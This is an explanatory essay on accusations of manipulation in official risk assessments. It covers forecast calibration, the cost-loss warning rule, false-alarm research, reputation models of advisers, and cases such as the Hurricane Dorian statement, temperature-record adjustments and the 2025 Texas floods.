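# Why official risk assessments get accused of manipulation, and what defends their credibility

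## What does it mean to accuse a risk assessment of manipulation?

An official risk assessment is a public body's statement of how likely or how bad a harm may be, made to guide decisions. Governments have issued storm warnings for more than 150 years. They now also publish assessments of floods, epidemics and the health of banks, and since 2023 several have set up institutes that test advanced AI models. These assessments affect where money and people go. People who dislike a result, or lose by it, often allege that somebody manipulated it, and "manipulated" can mean anything from forging a number to making a reasonable forecast that turned out wrong.

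The statements in a risk assessment commit their makers to different things. A forecast is a statement of what the forecaster expects to happen. If a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain on a few hundred days, anyone can check the forecasts by counting how often it rained. A scenario is a statement of what would happen if certain assumptions held. A health ministry might publish a curve of hospital admissions for a winter in which nobody changes their habits. The ministry is not predicting that curve, and actual admissions test its work only if people's habits stay the same.

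A stress test applies the same idea to banks. The supervisor imagines a crisis, such as a deep recession in which house prices fall by a third, and calculates how much each bank would lose and how much capital it would have left. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mainly its owners' money, that absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. A model evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, testers at a government institute might ask a model for help with a cyberattack in 400 different ways and count how often it helps.

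Only the forecast is automatically checked against events. A crisis almost never takes the form a supervisor imagined. A second tester can repeat a model evaluation, but going from "30 useful answers in 400 attempts" to "this model is dangerous" takes judgement, and later events may never show whether that judgement was right.

### Five charges

The most serious charge, and the easiest to prove, is that someone invented or altered a result. In 2019, for example, President Trump displayed a map of Hurricane Dorian that someone had altered with a marker. An accuser who has both the original and the altered version needs little other evidence. If the original is gone, an outsider may still be able to recompute the figure from the raw data.

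Shading a judgement means moving it away from what one believes because of how people will receive it. A forecaster might privately put the chance of a flood at 40% but publish 60%, because she expects more blame for a missed flood than for a false alarm. She might instead publish 20% to avoid driving away hotel guests. A single published number almost never reveals shading, since 60% is compatible with both a flood and a dry weekend. Her drafts or emails might reveal it. Without such evidence, the accuser needs a long record showing poor calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match how often floods occur. If floods followed only 40 of every 100 forecasts of 60%, the service overstates the chance of flooding. An honest error in its computer model would produce the same pattern, though, so the case becomes strong only if the service's internal numbers prove more accurate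 than its public ones, or if its errors consistently favour its interests. Forecasters also use scoring rules, which are formulas for grading probabilities, and some of these give forecasters the best expected score for reporting what they believe.

An assessor who chooses the question or the assumptions can also reach a convenient answer with correct arithmetic. A supervisor who wants every bank to pass a stress test can assume a mild recession. A tester who wants an AI model to look harmless can set tasks that are too hard for it, or give it too little time. Every assessment needs assumptions, so proof that somebody chose them is not evidence of manipulation. The relevant questions are whether the assessor changed the assumptions after seeing the first results, who asked for the change, and whether other equally reasonable assumptions would reverse the conclusion.

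An accusation of selective release means that every published figure is true but that the body left out figures that matter. To support it, the accuser needs a full list of what the body assessed and some sign that what it left out depended on what it found. Researchers in other fields deliberately create such lists. According to *Self Censorship of Hard Information*, a third of economists who run randomised trials file a plan in advance that details which outcomes they will publish, mainly to stop themselves from trying one analysis after another until something looks significant.

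The last charge, capture, is that the body has come to share the outlook of the industry it assesses. Its staff may be sincere, which makes capture the hardest of the five to prove. Movement of staff between agency and industry, or an agency's dependence on firms for data, access or fees, shows only that capture was possible. Better evidence would be a run of cases in which the agency treated firms more leniently than its own analysts' findings warranted, or more leniently than a less dependent body did after reviewing the same material.

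### Trust and trustworthiness

Public bodies tend to respond to such charges by worrying about trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, thinks they should start with trustworthiness. Other people decide whether to trust a body, but the body controls whether it deserves to be believed, which depends on whether it is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. O'Neill sees no sense in seeking more trust as such, because people who trust a fraud are worse off for it. She thinks the aim should be for people to place their trust well, which requires evidence they can judge.

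People's beliefs about how often an agency is wrong can depend more on trust than on its record, as American tornado warnings show. The National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm when nobody confirms a tornado in the warned area during the warned period, and about three in four of its tornado warnings are false alarms. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone shortly after tornadoes or tornado warnings in their counties and asked them to rate the frequency of local false alarms from 1 ("never") to 10. Nearly two thirds chose 1 or 2. After the researchers controlled for other factors, the actual false alarm ratio in a respondent's county did not predict the rating, but people who trusted their local weather providers more thought there were fewer false alarms. This misperception favors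 the forecasters, but it may not favor an agency that people already dislike.

### Why most good warnings come to nothing

Accusers seldom have drafts, raw data or a list of unpublished results. Usually they have an outcome that makes the assessment look wrong, such as a storm that turned away or an epidemic that shrank. How much that outcome proves depends on when a warning makes sense. Meteorologists have a simple rule for this, called the cost-loss rule.

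Let C be the cost of protecting against some event, L the loss that protection avoids if the event comes, and p the probability that it comes. Somebody who takes protection pays C whatever happens. Somebody who does not take it loses L with probability p, which is pL on average. Protection is the cheaper course when C is less than pL. Divide both sides by L, and the rule is to protect, and hence to warn, when

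p > C/L

If C = 1 and L = 10, the threshold is 10%. Suppose a forecaster correctly puts the probability at 20% on a hundred occasions. Protecting themselves every time costs people 100, while never doing so costs them about 200, because the event happens about 20 times. Acting on the warnings therefore halves their costs, yet on about 80 of those occasions they board up their windows and nothing arrives. If the probability were 10%, right at the threshold, that would happen about 90 times.

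Suppose the agency tires of the jokes and decides to warn only when the probability is above 50%. It would then give no warning on any of the hundred occasions. It would have fewer false alarms and might well gain a better reputation for accuracy, but the public would lose 200 instead of 100.

The rule simplifies, mainly by assuming that people care about average costs and that one C and one L apply to everyone. The second assumption is doubtful even for a single storm. Ten minutes in the basement is a small inconvenience for a family, while the resident of a mobile home has to get dressed and drive somewhere, and also has far more to lose by staying. A yes-or-no warning sets the same threshold for both. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, cite earlier work for the point that a yes-or-no forecast contains a hidden assumption about how many false alarms people will tolerate,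 whereas a stated probability lets them decide.

C is not trivial either. According to *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings*, Americans spent an average of 234 million person-hours a year under county-wide tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004. The paper values that time at $2.7 billion a year, or about $11.50 an hour.

If a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, the share of her warnings that turn out to be false alarms is one minus the average probability at which she warns. We would therefore expect the tornado figure of 75% from a competent service that warns at an average probability of 25%. But a sloppy service, or one that warns too readily to avoid blame, could have the same figure, so the ratio alone cannot distinguish between them.

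Fewer false alarms don't necessarily mean better forecasting. In the 2010s American tornado forecasters raised fewer false alarms but also missed more tornadoes. A specialist quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* said that "our skill hasn't changed" and that forecasters had adopted "a higher threshold for warning". A critic could have accused them of alarmism before the change or of negligence after it.

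Members of the public distinguish between reasonable warnings and unjustified ones. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents what a false alarm was, 41.1% described a reasonable warning that did not work out. Another 35.2% described a warning without just cause, which some attributed to honest mistakes and others to deceit; one said "they lied to us". But people can rarely tell which kind of warning they got. A well-judged warning at 25% probability feels the same as a baseless one to someone sheltering in a basement, and the Weather Service has no routine way to tell people that a given warning was a false alarm, or why.

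### Forecasts that people act on

Forecasts don't affect storms, but they can affect hazards that depend on how people behave. Suppose a health agency forecasts 8,000 hospital admissions next month. People cancel parties and work from home, and 2,000 patients arrive. The forecast was a fair account of where admissions were heading, but it defeated itself because publishing it changed what people did. To an accuser, it looks like a fourfold exaggeration.

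This dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe what would have happened that month if the agency had kept quiet. The agency will say that people's caution prevented 6,000 admissions, while its critics will say that the wave would have passed anyway. Both claims depend on an estimate of that unobserved month, and the people best placed to make one are often the modellers accused of manipulation.

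How much a forecast changes the outcome it predicts depends on its subject. Sheltering from a tornado does not affect the tornado, so a forecast of the tornado stays easy to check. A forecast of the deaths is harder to check because sheltering reduces them. Infections depend on behaviour at every stage. A warning about a bank can help cause the outcome it predicts, since a supervisor who declares a bank weak may start the rush of withdrawals that makes it fail, and then be credited with foresight she did not have.

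Scenarios attract a similar complaint for a different reason. A forecast gives the probability of an outcome, whereas a scenario gives the outcome, or its probability, if certain assumptions hold, without predicting whether they will. If the ministry's curve assumed that nobody would change their habits, and people did, the actual winter admissions don't test the curve, but newspapers and opposition politicians will compare the two anyway.

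Agencies, too, can treat a scenario as a forecast, as when one publishes only its worst scenario and uses it to call for drastic measures, while still being able to say that it never made a forecast. Critics can then fairly object to its choice of assumptions, whatever the outcome. The agency could answer them by stating how likely it thinks its assumptions are, which would make the scenario part of a forecast that outsiders could score.

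### Do false alarms cost credibility?

If sensible warnings come with false alarms, it matters how those alarms affect the people who live with them. The fear, familiar from the fable of the boy who cried wolf, is that people stop listening. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly with tornado warnings.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people where the recent false-alarm ratio was higher, holding other features of the tornado and the place constant. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. False alarms and the length of advance warning had effects of about the same size, so Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service could not save lives by moving its warning threshold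 in either direction.

Deaths are more objective evidence than survey answers, but casualty records do not show whether anybody ignored a warning. Places with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier there, such as in their radar coverage.

The telephone survey came closer to measuring behaviour, because Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done about a recent warning. Respondents in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything. The reported coefficient implies that a ratio ten percentage points higher went with about 18% lower odds of acting. The number of false alarms people thought they had experienced made no difference. So if the effect is real, people were responding to a frequency that they could not report when asked, which is possible but odd. The researchers urge caution, and the sample was weak.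 Only 11% of the numbers yielded an interview, two thirds of those who answered were women and 31% were over 65.

Lim and colleagues then did not find the effect. They ran four online surveys in the summer of 2016 with 4,162 adults in twelve south-eastern states, where most American tornado deaths happen. Respondents estimated the local false-alarm ratio at 39% on average, but the actual ratio in their counties was about 87%. Their estimates had almost no correlation with the actual ratios, and the actual ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. People who believed that false alarms were more common were, if anything, slightly more likely to have acted. Respondents reported more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning itself, and no more anger.

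This does not overturn the earlier work. Three in ten of these respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm. When most of a sample has a false alarm ratio near 100%, a survey has little power to detect the effect of a higher ratio. The respondents were also recalling a tornado from an unspecified date, whereas the telephone interviewers had asked about an event of the past few weeks.

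Other studies disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to heed warnings, and the same study is sometimes cited on both sides. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the Weather Service, and lower trust to weaker intentions to respond to a hypothetical future warning. PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, presented a laboratory experiment at the University of Washington as the first evidence that false alarms make people disregard weather warnings. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against such an effect, because lower false-alarm ratios did not significantly change how many people complied.

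It is also hard to isolate the effect of false alarms in surveys, because places with different false alarm rates also differ in income, housing and much else. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, avoided this problem with a randomised online experiment on a general sample from the United Kingdom. In each of ten rounds, participants received 500 points and a forecast of how likely an extreme season was, with a warning if the stated chance was 60% or more. They then said how much they would pay for protection. One group saw accurate forecasts for the first nine rounds, with false alarms in 14% of rounds, while another saw forecasts that produced false alarms in about 47%. The second group paid less for protection after a warning, but the difference was small compared with the effect of the stated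 probability, to which they continued to respond.

The experimenters gave one group extra false alarms by overstating the danger. When the true risk was between 15% and 40%, this group saw a figure between 60% and 85%, so participants who discounted those forecasts were judging the forecaster correctly. The experiment does not measure how people would treat a service that honestly reports a 20% risk and issues a warning because protection is cheap.

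How a forecaster words the advice may matter more. In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2017) had people play a game with the same structure as the cost-loss rule. Some got a flat recommendation and others got the probability. How much the forecast influenced them depended on whether it supported what they would have done anyway or called for the exceptional, protective action.

The most likely reading of this evidence is a modest cry-wolf effect, though estimates range from substantially more deaths to no detectable change. There is much less support for the idea that people count false alarms and lose trust accordingly, since their counts are wrong by a factor of two.

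### Slovic's asymmetry

News that reflects on the character of the people in charge does affect trust, according to evidence from the psychologist Paul Slovic. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) describes a study in which 103 college students read 45 invented news items about the management of a nuclear power plant near their homes. They said whether each item would raise or lower their trust and rated the strength of the effect from 1 to 7. Bad news, such as the discovery that officials had covered up a safety problem, had much stronger effects than good news, such as a year without safety problems. The only good item with a strong effect was that a board of local citizens had the legal power to shut the plant down. Slovic concluded that trust is easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle.

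He gave several reasons for it. Bad news is usually a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, while safety mostly consists of nothing happening. People also give bad news more weight and find its sources more credible. Those who distrust an agency tend to stay distrustful because they avoid the contact that might change their minds.

The study recorded how students expected their trust to change, but did not track actual trust over time. The items may also have been poorly matched, since a cover-up is bigger news than a quiet year. Still, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, found the same pattern in a British survey of 396 people about genetically modified food, and also examined how far existing opinions account for it. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports evidence from two surveys, on nuclear power and the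 food supply, that both the kind of news and people's initial trust matter. That makes the principle less bleak for an agency with a good reputation, and rather worse for one without. In *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) reviews the field and warns that most studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about causes.

### Why an honest adviser might shade

An agency that believes its reputation is fragile has a reason to say what people expect a trustworthy agency to say. The economist Stephen Morris shows in *Political Correctness* (2001) how this incentive can lead even an unbiased adviser to give dishonest advice. His example is a social scientist who has concluded, for reasons unrelated to racism, that affirmative action is a poor policy. If she says so, her listener will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on everything else. So she may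 recommend a policy she thinks is mistaken, purely so that her listener will still trust her advice later.

The model has two periods. In each, the world is in state 0 or state 1 with equal probability, and the adviser sees a signal that is correct with probability γ, greater than one half. She then sends a message, 0 or 1. The listener acts on the message, learns the true state, and revises his opinion of her. With probability λ she is good, meaning she wants what he wants. Otherwise she is biased and always wants him to act as if the state were 1. He doesn't know which type she is.

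For an official risk assessment, let state 1 be "danger" and let the biased type be an agency that exaggerates to win a larger budget. Suppose that λ is 80%, γ is 75%, the good agency reports its signal truthfully, and the biased one always reports danger. In Morris's model, the biased adviser does this at this level of accuracy if she cares equally about the two periods.

Suppose a listener is 80% sure that the agency is good rather than biased, and the agency says "danger" and the danger comes. A good agency would have said so 75% of the time and a biased one every time. By Bayes' rule, the listener's belief that the agency is good falls to 0.8 × 0.75 / (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2) = 75%, even though the warning was correct. If the danger does not come, the same calculation gives 50%. If the agency says "safe", the belief rises to 100%, because only a good agency ever says that, and it stays there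 even if disaster follows.

Reassurance therefore raises the agency's standing and warning lowers it, whatever happens next. A good agency that sees danger must weigh the benefit of a correct decision now against its influence over later ones. If the later decisions matter enough, it will not report truthfully. Morris proves that no message in the first period then carries any information, because the listener knows that even good agencies have a motive to say "safe". This means an adviser can become less informative when she cares more about her reputation.

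In Morris's model, concern for reputation also restrains biased advisers and helps listeners identify them, and whether these benefits outweigh the harm depends on the model's parameters. The incentive also depends on which bias people suspect, so an agency suspected of protecting an industry has the opposite incentive, to sound alarmed. If people suspect that it could be biased in either direction, and it can choose from a range of messages, Morris expects the messages to bunch in the middle. *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) shows that unbiased experts sometimes take the unpopular position on purpose, also for the sake of reputation, so an unpopular statement doesn't prove honesty either.

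This proof shows that well-meaning people can have an incentive to shade their findings, under assumptions that real offices only partly meet. It is not evidence that any given agency does so. Many officials dislike lying for its own sake, and Morris notes that such an adviser would be more likely to keep telling the truth.

The most important assumption in Morris's model is that the adviser's information is an expert's impression, which she cannot prove. If she could prove afterwards what signal she had seen, concern for her reputation would keep her from misreporting it, but she could still withhold it. *Self Censorship of Hard Information* extends the argument to findings that anyone could check. In that setting, an adviser who values her reputation still withholds findings if a biased adviser would have been more likely to publish them. That result applies to advisers who have not committed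 beforehand to publishing whatever they find.

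## What have weather services been accused of?

People have accused weather services of exaggerating storms, doctoring the climate record, bending forecasts to suit a president and even steering hurricanes. Most of these accusations failed when checked. The main exception is an American case from September 2019, in which forecasters got the storm right and officials above them publicly rebuked them.

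### Hurricane Dorian

The National Weather Service is part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), an agency of the Department of Commerce. In late August 2019, it was tracking Hurricane Dorian as the storm approached Florida. Some early model runs showed Dorian crossing Florida into the Gulf of Mexico, from where it might have reached Alabama. By August 31, the expected track had moved so far east that the state of Alabama stopped its regular briefings on the storm.

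The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reconstructed the following week almost hour by hour in its *Evaluation of NOAA’s September 6, 2019, Statement About Hurricane Dorian Forecasts* (2020). At 10:51 on Sunday morning, President Trump tweeted that several states, including Alabama, would "most likely be hit (much) harder than anticipated". Twenty minutes later, the Weather Service's Birmingham office tweeted that "Alabama will NOT see any impacts from #Dorian". All three forecasters on shift testified that they had not seen the president's tweet, although the office's tweet looked like a deliberate contradiction of it. The office had taken six phone calls that morning from people worried about the hurricane, four of them before the president's tweet. The inspector general found no evidence against the forecasters.

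NOAA's leaders knew this by the next day but did not say so in public. Julie Roberts, the political appointee who ran NOAA's communications, thought the story was a White House matter and would fade if NOAA left it alone. But the president kept tweeting about Alabama, and on September 4 he displayed a NOAA map on which someone had used a marker to extend the storm's forecast path into the state. Neil Jacobs, an atmospheric scientist and NOAA's acting head at the time, said the map had no such mark when NOAA left it at the White House on August 29.

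The next evening Mick Mulvaney, the acting White House chief of staff, emailed Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross that the Weather Service appeared to have "intentionally contradicted the president", who wanted "either a correction or an explanation or both". Ross's chief of staff, Michael Walsh, texted Jacobs and Roberts at about one in the morning. Roberts testified that Walsh told her by phone that jobs were on the line, which Walsh denied. Jacobs had planned to work on the hurricane at the federal emergency centre that day, but instead spent it in a Commerce Department conference room, where a department lawyer, David Dewhirst, typed a public statement. Dewhirst saved no earlier versions, and the participants gave conflicting accounts of who wrote what.

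NOAA released the unsigned statement on the afternoon of the day Dorian came ashore in North Carolina. In it, NOAA said its information had shown that tropical-storm-force winds could affect Alabama, and that the Birmingham tweet had used absolute terms that did not match the probabilities.

The objection to the tweet was literally correct. That morning, NOAA's map gave a small corner of Alabama a 5–10% chance of winds above 39 miles per hour, so "NOT any impacts" was too strong. But the Birmingham office typically looks for a probability of 30–40% before it issues a watch and 50–60% before a warning, and the odds for Alabama had been falling. The same map gave part of Cuba the same chance, although one forecaster saw no way for the storm to turn there. Jacobs himself called the objection "splitting hairs over a technicality", and he had texted Walsh that winds of 39 miles per hour would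 only have meant a windy day.

The marked map is a plain case of an altered result. The statement fits a different charge, choosing the question to get a convenient answer. It addressed whether Alabama's probability had ever been above zero, a question chosen after the president had spoken and because the White House wanted a correction. If the question had been whether forecasters on September 1 expected Dorian to hit Alabama, the answer would have been no. Nobody appears to have altered or biased the forecasts of the storm, which predicted Dorian's track more accurately than the hurricane centre's five-year average.

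### What the integrity policy achieved

Within five days of the statement, four people had filed complaints under NOAA's written scientific integrity policy. They included Craig McLean, NOAA's acting chief scientist, and Jane Lubchenco, a former head of the agency. NOAA's integrity officer gave the investigation to an outside body, the National Academy of Public Administration.

The academy's panel rejected the allegation that NOAA's leaders had improperly limited forecasters' contact with the press, because the agency routinely sent media questions through its communications office during major storms. It upheld two other allegations against Jacobs and Roberts. They had not let the Birmingham forecasters review a statement about the forecasters' own work, and they had issued it under pressure from the Commerce Department, damaging NOAA's reputation for independence. Stephen Volz, who ran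 NOAA's satellite division and had no part in the affair, made the final decision. In *Final Decision on Allegations of Scientific Misconduct*, Volz (2020) accepted every finding.

Jacobs argued that the policy covered scientific work, not tweets or press statements, and that nobody had suppressed or altered any findings (Thomas and Schwarber, 2020, *NOAA Leaders Clash Over Hurricane Dorian Scandal*). Volz accepted that Jacobs and Roberts had thought the statement a bad idea and had twice recommended removing the reference to Birmingham. Jacobs told the inspector general that if he had resigned or refused, the department would have put out something worse. This is plausible, since he remembered an earlier, much harsher draft, but no copy of it survives. McLean thought the pressure was no excuse, because the head of a scientific agency must be prepared to resign.

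The inspector general found no credible evidence that anyone had directly threatened to fire Jacobs, but thought it reasonable for him to infer that his job depended on complying.

The policy's main weakness was that it applied only to people at NOAA. The panel therefore could not judge the officials at the Commerce Department and the White House who had wanted the statement, and it did not interview them. The inspector general, who could examine the department, concluded that it had run a flawed process and required NOAA to issue a statement that did not serve NOAA's interests. Government Executive (2020) reported that the inspector general also accused the department of obstructing publication of the full report, which the department denied.

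The panel also did not recommend a penalty. In a letter responding to its report, Lubchenco, Spinrad and Rosenberg asked NOAA to repudiate the misconduct publicly and take disciplinary action, arguing that the policy needed "real consequences" to be effective. Roberts had already moved to another Commerce agency in December 2019, and Jacobs remained in charge of NOAA. The policy gave insiders a way to complain and led to a public finding against the agency's serving head within nine months, which is more than most accusers of official bodies get, but there is little sign that the finding did him much harm.

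President Trump nominated Jacobs to lead NOAA again in 2025. In July, days before a Senate committee was due to vote on the nomination, NOAA put Volz on leave, along with Jeff Dillen, an agency lawyer who had led the integrity investigation with him. A NOAA spokeswoman said that Dillen's leave concerned his performance and that Volz's was unrelated (Freedman, *Two senior NOAA officials were just placed on leave*). The timing is suspicious, but it does not prove retaliation. The Senate confirmed Jacobs in October by 51 votes to 47, in a single vote on 107 nominees (The Hill, *‘Sharpiegate’ meteorologist confirmed as NOAA chief*). People inside the agency also respect him for his scientific expertise, according to Cusick (2025), *Neil Jacobs takes the helm at NOAA for second time*. Volz was still on leave in March 2026 (Foust, 2026, *Suspended NOAA satellite chief warns of threats to federal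 science programs*), and Jacobs was still NOAA's administrator in late November (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*).

*Restoring Gold Standard Science*, a White House executive order of May 2025, also changed how agencies handle complaints. Each agency head now designates a political appointee to run the process that evaluates alleged violations, and no other process may handle them unless a law requires it. NOAA's *Gold Standard Science* page still links to the agency's integrity policy and to instructions for submitting an allegation, but a complaint about Jacobs would now go into a process run by someone he had designated. The order also defines scientific misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism in research. A true but misleading press statement would probably not fit that definition, although a separate rule requires employees to communicate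 scientific information consistently with the underlying analysis.

### Did "hype" keep people at home during Irma?

Two years before Dorian, critics accused forecasters and the media of exaggerating Hurricane Irma. As the storm approached Florida in early September 2017, the radio host Rush Limbaugh, who left his Palm Beach home a few days later, suggested that hurricane coverage served retailers, television stations and people who wanted to promote concern about climate change.

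Long, Chen and Rohla (2020), in *Political Storms*, examined whether such talk affected evacuation. They used location data from 2.7 million smartphones in Florida and Texas to see whether each phone's owner left home for a hurricane, and precinct results from the 2016 presidential election to estimate roughly how that person had voted. About 45% of likely Clinton voters evacuated before Irma, compared with 34% of likely Trump voters. A gap of 10 to 11 percentage points remained among people living within 150 metres of each other, who faced nearly the same wind and water. They found no such gap in the earlier hurricanes they studied, Matthew in 2016 and Harvey in August 2017.

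This study is better evidence about behaviour than the tornado surveys because it recorded people's movements instead of asking them to remember. It is weaker evidence about the cause. Nobody observed who had listened to Limbaugh, and anything else that lowered Republicans' trust in official warnings between 2016 and September 2017 would produce the same pattern in Florida. Comparison with Harvey does only a little to rule this out, because that storm struck Texas, where Houston's leaders had advised residents not to evacuate. People's votes were also guessed from neighbourhood totals. And someone in a solid house outside the flood zone may be safer staying there than driving on a crowded road.

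The accusation was weak. Irma came ashore in the Florida Keys as a Category 4 hurricane, and Miami escaped the worst because the track shifted west, an error that a sensible warning allows for. Limbaugh's point about incentives is partly fair to make about television stations, which gain viewers from a frightening storm, but he offered no evidence that Weather Service forecasters had exaggerated.

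### Adjusting the thermometers

Critics also accuse weather agencies of doctoring the temperature record to exaggerate global warming. The agencies do change old readings, and in the United States the changes make the warming trend steeper.

Weather stations were never designed to measure slow changes over a century. One problem is the time of day at which American volunteers read their thermometers. A traditional maximum thermometer shows the highest temperature since somebody last reset it. If an observer resets it at 5 p.m. on a Monday, when it is 34 degrees Celsius, and Tuesday reaches only 27, the thermometer still shows about 34 on Tuesday evening, so one hot afternoon counts twice. An observer who resets the thermometers in the morning tends to count cold nights twice instead. Over the twentieth century many American observers switched from afternoon to morning readings, which made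 the raw record cool for reasons unrelated to the weather. In the 1980s many stations also received electronic sensors that recorded slightly lower daily maximums than the old glass thermometers.

Stations also move, for example from a city rooftop to an airport. To catch such changes, NOAA's software compares each station with its neighbours. If one station's readings suddenly drop by half a degree relative to its neighbours' and stay there, the likely cause is a move or a new instrument, and the software corrects for the change.

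Adjustments to ocean temperatures work in the opposite direction. Sailors used to measure sea temperature by hauling up a bucket of water, which cooled by evaporation before they read the thermometer. Scientists therefore raise the early ocean readings, which reduces the measured warming since then. Because the ocean covers most of the planet, the adjustments as a whole reduce the long-term global warming trend, so an agency that wanted to exaggerate warming would get a larger trend from the raw data.

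Richard Muller, a physicist at the University of California, Berkeley, was an outsider who tested the charge by rebuilding the temperature record. He had publicly criticised some climate research and thought that sceptics had raised fair questions about poorly sited stations, the heat of growing cities and the choice of data. In 2010 he helped start the Berkeley Earth project, whose funders included a foundation of Charles Koch, an industrialist known for opposing climate regulation. The team used records from far more stations than earlier groups had. When a station's record showed a sudden break, they usually split it there, treated the pieces as separate stations and used a statistical model to fit them together.

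In 2011 the team reported that land temperatures had risen by about 0.9 degrees Celsius since the 1950s, close to what NOAA, NASA and the British record showed. Neither city heat nor badly sited stations explained the rise. The next year Muller wrote in The New York Times that he now thought humans were almost entirely the cause. Anthony Watts, a blogger who had led the criticism of American stations, had said beforehand that he would accept the project's result, but he rejected it.

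Berkeley Earth used an independent method but mostly the same thermometers as the official records. Newer stations provide a separate check. Since the 2000s NOAA has run a network of remote American stations with triplicate sensors, whose readings need no such adjustments. Hausfather, Cowtan and colleagues (2016) found that adjustments brought readings from older stations closer to those from nearby stations in this network. In 2015 NOAA revised its sea temperatures and found greater recent warming, and Lamar Smith, the chairman of the House science committee, demanded its scientists' emails. In 2017 another group led by Hausfather, who also worked with Berkeley Earth, built separate records from buoys, satellites and floating robots. All of them agreed better with NOAA's new figures than with its old ones.

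John Bates, a retired NOAA scientist, accused the 2015 team of rushing its paper and failing to archive its data properly, but he told reporters that he was not alleging tampering. The charge that the record was doctored has therefore failed, though the complaint about record-keeping deserved consideration.

### Weather control

In October 2024, a week after Hurricane Helene devastated parts of the south-eastern United States, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican member of Congress from Georgia, wrote "Yes they can control the weather", without saying who "they" were. Similar rumours spread as Hurricane Milton approached Florida. NOAA published a denial, and several meteorologists reported death threats.

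The accusation that the government creates or steers hurricanes lies outside the five charges, because it concerns the storm itself and not what officials said about it. No known technique can create or steer a hurricane, but the accusation grew around a few facts. From 1962 to 1983 the American government ran Project Stormfury, which tried to weaken hurricanes by dropping silver iodide into them and ended without showing that the method worked. Several states and private companies still seed clouds to get more rain or snow, and a 1971 law requires them to report this to NOAA. Seeding only works on a cloud that is already close to raining, though, and when the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reviewed the evidence in 2024, it found estimates of extra precipitation from zero to 20%.

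The rumours returned in July 2025, when floods killed more than 130 people in central Texas. Two days earlier, the company Rainmaker had seeded two clouds more than 100 miles from the worst flooding. Even 20% more rain from those clouds could not have caused the flood, which drew on moisture left by a tropical storm. In the same week, a man damaged a television station's weather radar in Oklahoma City, after an anti-government group had for months described government weather radars as weapons.

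### The Texas floods

A more serious dispute about the same floods was over the warnings. Texas's emergency management chief, Nim Kidd, said the forecasts had not predicted so much rain. Democrats blamed the Trump administration, which had cut the Weather Service's staff that spring. On July 11 three House Democrats, Casar, Crockett and Garcia (2025), asked the Commerce Department's inspector general for an urgent investigation.

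Kidd was right that the forecasts issued beforehand gave rainfall totals well below what fell in the hardest-hit places. But the Weather Service issued a flood watch on the afternoon of July 3 and a flash flood warning for Kerr County, where most of the victims died, at 1:14 the next morning. By its account, the warning came more than three hours before flooding reached the level that calls for one. At 4:03 a.m. it declared a flash flood emergency, its most urgent alert.

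The responsible office had five people on duty that night instead of the usual two, and an official of the forecasters' union said that staffing had been adequate, so the simplest version of the staffing charge does not fit this timeline. A narrower version is harder to dismiss, because the office had no warning coordination meteorologist. The man who held that job had taken early retirement in the spring. The person in that post builds working relationships with local emergency managers, and the warnings failed at the local end. Kerr County had no flood sirens along the river, and its emergency management coordinator later testified that he had been ill and asleep during the critical hours. It is impossible to know whether a familiar caller from the Weather Service would have woken him in time.

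Kidd complained about an inaccurate forecast and the Democrats about an agency's capacity to do its work, so neither was really alleging manipulation. Capacity still affects whether an agency deserves trust, even if all its staff are honest. According to CBS News' *National Weather Service faces hurricane season with less experienced staff, missing data* (2026), the Weather Service lost about 15% of its staff to federal cuts in 2025, and in 2026 it was hiring hundreds of entry-level employees.

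## What does a published forecast record prove?

The National Hurricane Center, the part of the Weather Service that forecast Dorian, scores its own forecasts, and anyone can download the individual errors back to 1970 from its *Forecast Verification* website. A record like this is good evidence of competence and of whether errors lean in one direction, but weaker evidence about motives. For some risks, nobody can compile such a record.

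### How the hurricane centre scores itself

The centre issues a forecast every six hours while a tropical cyclone (a hurricane, a tropical storm or a weaker tropical depression) is active. Each forecast gives the storm's expected position and maximum sustained wind at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the storm, the centre's specialists review all the available data and produce the "best track", their final estimate of the storm's position and strength at six-hour intervals.

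Track error is the shortest distance over the earth's surface between a storm's forecast position and its best-track position at the same moment. If a forecast made at noon on Monday was off by 60 nautical miles (about 69 miles) for noon on Wednesday, the 48-hour track error is 60 nautical miles, whether the storm went left of its forecast path or moved more slowly than forecast. Intensity error is the difference between the forecast and best-track wind speeds, regardless of which is higher. A forecast of 60 knots for a storm that reached 75 has an error of 15 knots.

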